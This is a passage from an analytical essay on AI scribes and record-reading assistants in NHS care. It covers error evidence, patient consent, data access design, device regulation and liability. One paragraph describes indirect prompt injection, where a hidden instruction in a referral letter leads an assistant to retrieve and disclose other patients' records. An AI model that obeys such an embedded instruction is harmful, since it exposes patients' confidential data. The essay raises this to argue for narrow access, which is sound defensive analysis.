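They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Another review, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, reports a randomised trial in which two scribes, DAX and Nabla, improved clinicians' well-being. Scribes therefore probably make the work less tiring, but the evidence for large gains in NHS capacity comes from one department. In November 2026, Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* still described the effect on cost and safety as poorly understood. Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) reported on another local pilot that month.

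The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. In the GP survey, 55% of users rated the scribe's output as better than standard notes, but 32% found errors often or always, and 14% said these frequent errors included some with significant or critical implications. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, collected 44 stories from people who chose to write in. Stanciuc describes several of the mistakes it found. One patient received a false diagnosis of demyelination, a form of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis, because the scribe left out the word "null". Another scribe recorded a doctor's advice to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

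Stories like these cannot show how often AI scribes make mistakes, and Healthwatch England accepts that nobody knows whether scribes make more than clinicians do. But a busy reader can easily miss a scribe's mistakes, because a language model writes wrong sentences as smoothly as right ones, without the signs of carelessness that a badly typed note has.

### One consultation, step by step

Suppose a woman sees her GP about migraines and mentions in passing that her husband drinks too much. The practice uses an AI scribe from a software firm, which pays a larger company for access to its language model. This arrangement is common, though some suppliers run their own models and some newer models produce the note directly from the audio.

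The rules come mainly from NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, guidance that the ICO and the National Data Guardian helped to write. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) dates it to April 2026. Applied to this patient, it gives the following:

| Step | What happens | Legal roles | What the GP tells her |
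|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | A microphone records both voices | Practice is controller, scribe firm is processor | At the start: a tool will record and take notes, and she can refuse |
| Transcript | Speech recognition turns the sound into text | The same | Details are in the privacy notice |
| Prompt | The software joins the transcript to a template and instructions, and sometimes adds details from her record | The same | Nothing separate |
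| Model | The language model drafts a note | The model company is a sub-processor, working for the scribe firm | Nothing that names the company |
| Note | The GP corrects the draft and saves it | Practice is controller | The GP will check the notes |
| Deletion | The scribe firm deletes the recording and transcript | Practice sets the period, scribe firm carries it out | The recording goes once the notes are right |
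| Reuse | The scribe firm keeps data to improve its product | Scribe firm is probably a controller, alone or jointly | Nothing, as the suggested wording does not cover this |

Under the UK GDPR, the scribe firm needs the practice's authorisation to use the model company. It must bind that company to the same data protection duties and is liable to the practice if the company fails to meet them. NHS England also expects the GP to consider leaving out what the woman said about her husband, who is not the patient here and has not given consent.

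The patient knows far more than the Royal Free's patients did, because she hears about the recording before it starts and can stop it. She still may not know which companies will process her words. The Royal Free's website had the same gap in 2016. A practice could fix this by listing the scribe firm, the model company and the country where each processes data on one page linked from the privacy notice.

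NHS England says that organisations can delete the recording and transcript once a professional has approved the summary, unless they need them longer to monitor the tool. This is sensible data minimisation, but it makes mistakes harder to trace. If the woman reads the note in the NHS App two weeks later and finds a drug she has never taken, nobody can check what she said or tell whether the speech recognition misheard a word or the language model invented it. Keeping the recording for a short fixed period after the note appears in the app, perhaps 30 days, would let her challenge it. The GP would then have to change the standard wording, which states that the recording is deleted as soon as the notes are checked.

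### Consent to the notes and consent to improving the product

NHS England treats an AI scribe as a new way of writing up a consultation, which has always been part of direct care. Clinicians may therefore rely on implied consent, provided they tell the patient about the tool at the start of each session, and they cannot use it if the patient objects. Patients must be told because the technology is new, so clinicians cannot reasonably assume that people know about it. Caldicott's reasoning was similar.

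This is a much better use of implied consent than the Royal Free's. The patient knows about the processing, it concerns her own treatment, and she can say no. But it works only if clinicians tell patients, and some do not. One patient told Healthwatch England they felt "violated" when they learned days later that the surgery had microphones in its consulting rooms. In an April 2026 YouGov poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England, nearly 90% of those with a recent appointment were unaware of any scribe, though many of them probably saw clinicians who did not use one.

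Patients would like more say than the guidance gives them. In the poll, 81% wanted professionals to tell them and ask for consent before using a scribe, and another 11% wanted only the option to opt out. At a routine health check, 48% would be comfortable with a scribe, compared with 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. Someone who has come to talk about a violent partner may find it hard to object to the scribe first, and may not mention the abuse. Healthwatch England therefore wants practices to tell people when they book, and clinicians to switch the tool off on request for sensitive topics.

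In the Great Ormond Street study, 92% of patients agreed when given the choice, according to HTN, so few patients would refuse if asked. Asking would also settle whether the consent was real. The argument against formal consent is that a ten-minute appointment has little room for it, but the question takes only a few seconds. NHS England instead suggests that clinicians may not need to mention scribes every time once patients know them well. That would be lawful under the expectations test, but it shows a weakness in the test, because a practice can change what patients reasonably expect by using the technology until it seems ordinary.

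Testing is harder to classify. If a GP checks a scribe's draft against the consultation just ended, the check is part of that patient's care. A hospital that samples notes for errors can also make a good case that this is direct care, because Caldicott's 2013 definition includes local audit of safety and quality. A supplier that collects transcripts to improve the product for its other customers is developing technology, which she did not count as direct care. NHS England's guidance on scribes expressly leaves out research and the training of new products, and tells organisations to make sure suppliers do not use patient data for anything beyond the individual's care.

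The supplier will probably answer that it needs real speech to reduce errors, especially for patients with regional accents, speech impairments or English as a second language. The need is real, and current tools serve these patients worst. They are also easy to ask, since they are already talking to a clinician. A hospital could invite them to donate a recording, and ask for that consent separately from consent for their care.

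The boundary between a test and research remains unclear nine years after the Streams ruling. When the government's advisers on AI regulation reported in September 2026, the Health Research Authority (2026) said it had asked them for more clarity on when AI activities count as research.

### A pilot with 400,000 records

Scribes need little data because the patient supplies most of it by talking. A tool needs more when it also reads the medical record, for example to draft a discharge letter or answer a doctor's question about past treatment. In a hypothetical example, a hospital trust has 400,000 patient records averaging 200 documents each, and it wants to try an assistant with 300 clinic patients over four months, the longest pilot NHS England allows.

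The quickest method is to give the supplier a searchable copy of everything, so that the assistant can answer about anyone. The alternative opens one record at a time:

1. The clinician opens the patient's record in the hospital's own system and starts the assistant from there.
2. The hospital's system gives the assistant a temporary permission to read that record and no other.
3. The assistant retrieves what the task needs, such as recent letters and the medication list, and drafts the text.
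4. The clinician checks the draft and saves it, the permission ends, and the supplier deletes its working copy.

| | Copy of everything | One record at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Records the assistant can reach | 400,000 | 300 |
| Records held for each patient helped | 400,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 1,333 | 1 |
| Documents exposed if the supplier has a breach | 80,000,000 | At most 60,000, and far fewer after deletion |
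| People to inform | 400,000 | 300 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 326, if 92% agree |

In the first design, 99.9% of the people whose records the supplier holds get nothing from the pilot. The Streams tests had the same fault to a greater degree, with DeepMind holding 5,300 to 8,000 records for each patient whose record testers opened.

Loading more records does not make the test more informative. Suppose that the assistant makes no dangerous error in 300 consultations. A standard rule of thumb in statistics gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, as about 3 divided by the number of cases:

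3 ÷ 300 = 1%

The hospital would need 3,000 consultations to bring that limit down to 0.1%. It would learn nothing more about errors from the 399,700 unused records.

DeepMind argued that a hospital cannot predict which patients will return. This is still true, but the hospital does not need to predict it if an AI assistant opens each patient's record when they arrive. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* now recommends that buyers consider tools that start from inside an open patient record, using a common standard called SMART on FHIR. This may still be expensive for a hospital with old systems, and the cost could be a good reason to delay a pilot.

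General-purpose models add a security reason, which did not apply to Streams, for limiting access to patient records. They take instructions in ordinary language and cannot reliably separate a command from the text they process. A referral letter could contain a hidden instruction to look up other patients and include their details in the answer. NHS England warns that attackers can use this method, called indirect prompt injection, to extract personal data. An assistant that can access only one patient's record has no other patients' details to reveal.

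Some tasks, such as finding every patient who has missed a follow-up scan, need records for the whole population. A hospital should treat such a task as a separate project with its own legal basis, as Caldicott's office described for searches for people at risk. The project should not follow automatically from a pilot for writing letters.

### The dispute over medical devices

NHS England issued its first guidance on scribes in April 2025. At first it required every supplier on its official list to register its product with the medical device regulator, the MHRA, in Class I, the same low-risk class as Streams. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA took a narrower view in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under this guidance, a product that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device, but one that suggests diagnoses or orders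 tests by itself is.

The law defines a medical device by its intended purpose, which depends on what the manufacturer claims in its instructions and advertising. The MHRA's nine examples include two AI scribes with identical functions. The first only summarises conversations and is not a device, but the second is one because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The MHRA will not accept a disclaimer from a company that makes medical claims elsewhere.

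The Royal College of Physicians objected that similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently. It argued that a scribe does more than transcribe, because it also selects what is important enough to include, and that responsibility for errors would now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say that doctors are not trained to judge these products' accuracy.

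Suppliers welcomed the decision. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, called the earlier requirement a cautious interim measure. It argued that an AI scribe should not face the same rules as software that reads scans, and noted that any trust can still require device registration when buying one.

The MHRA has probably read the 2002 regulations correctly, but the result is odd. Streams needed registration although it applied only a fixed formula, while a language model that can drop the word "null" from a test result does not. Registration would not have prevented that mistake, since manufacturers of Class I devices assess their own products. Fortune (2025) described an AI summary that added a false diagnosis to a patient's record, although the product was in the low-risk class. Registration does, however, require manufacturers to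 monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the regulator. Manufacturers of most scribes no longer have that duty, and its loss matters more than how the products are classified.

### When the supplier changes the model

The Great Ormond Street team asked for the TORTUS software to stay the same throughout the study, and the supplier switched off updates at every site. In ordinary use, a supplier can replace the underlying model at any time, and the company that makes that model can retire the old version. The hospital's evidence may then be about a version that is no longer available.

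The hospital is still responsible for the result. On the day of the device ruling, NHS England and the MHRA wrote to trusts in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), asking boards to make sure that contracts let them audit the supplier and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. NHS England's guidance also tells organisations to collect their own monitoring data rather than rely on the manufacturer's. A trust could do this cheaply by keeping a set of acted consultations with known correct notes and running them through every new version before staff use it. DeepMind ran a similar check before each update to Streams.

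Small practices cannot easily do this, and the national list does not do it for them, because suppliers certify themselves. NHS England's February notice inviting applications, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026), committed officials only to checking that each submission was complete. By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers and left "all assurance and decision-making" to local organisations. A GP practice could easily mistake a supplier's place on the list for approval.

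The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, called for closer supervision in its report of 10 September 2026. The UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* had said that the commission would include experts from Google and Microsoft. According to the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it recommended staged authorisation for new models, like learner plates for drivers, continuous monitoring of AI medical devices, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. Ministers have yet to respond formally. Unless they also change the definition of a device, the monitoring would not cover scribes that only summarise, which are the kind most clinicians use.

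### Subcontractors and liability

A scribe firm may rent servers from one company and a model from another, and each may have its own suppliers. Data protection law makes the practice responsible for choosing processors that offer adequate guarantees, but a GP has few ways to inspect a model company's data centre. NHS England acknowledges that outside AI products are opaque, which makes impact assessments difficult. It has published templates for the assessment and the contract, which at least help practices raise the right questions before recording starts.

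A patient harmed by a wrong note would have a claim against the hospital or practice first. NHS England considers that a trust cannot transfer its duty of care to a contractor, so the trust may have to pay if the supplier lacks insurance or denies responsibility. It could then try to recover the money under its contract with the supplier. Courts have decided few such cases. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a taskforce led by a senior judge has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a claimant must sue a person or an organisation.

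Clinicians reasonably worry that they will be the easiest to blame for errors. NHS England holds the user "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of each note, while scribes are bought on the argument that clinicians will spend less time on notes. Checking every line properly reduces the time saved, but skimming will miss errors such as an omitted word. If a trust counts the minutes saved without measuring how many errors staff catch, it rewards skimming. Trusts could compare a sample of signed notes with recordings during a pilot and make appointments long enough for careful checking.

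### Tools that nobody approved

In June 2025 NHS England warned GPs and hospitals that some uses of unapproved AI software could break data protection rules and put patients at risk, Fortune reported. Unapproved use had begun earlier. In early 2024 Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British GPs, and one in five said they had used generative AI tools in their clinical work. AI use has since become widespread. Robinson (2026), in *Survey*, reported that nine in ten NHS staff surveyed used AI and that three-quarters regularly felt overstretched. The nine-in-ten figure includes approved tools, so it does not show how many staff break the rules.

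If a junior doctor pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot on a personal account to draft a letter, and the hospital has no contract with the chatbot's owner, the company is not the hospital's processor and owes it no duty to delete the text or keep it out of training data. The company decides what to do with the text under its own consumer terms, which makes it a controller. The doctor has probably breached the patient's confidence, and the hospital may have failed in its duty to keep data secure, particularly if it knew about the practice and did nothing. The patient does not know about any of this, and there is no agreement that a journalist could later obtain, as there was for DeepMind's copy of the Royal Free records.

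A hospital can block chatbot websites on its own computers, but not on its staff's phones. NHS England tells clinicians to use only products their organisation has approved and, where there is no policy, to speak to the people responsible for IT, safety or information governance. Doctors may not have time to follow this advice. Staff who have an approved scribe in the record system have much less reason to paste notes into their own chatbot accounts, so a trust that takes two years to choose one risks more staff doing so in the meantime.
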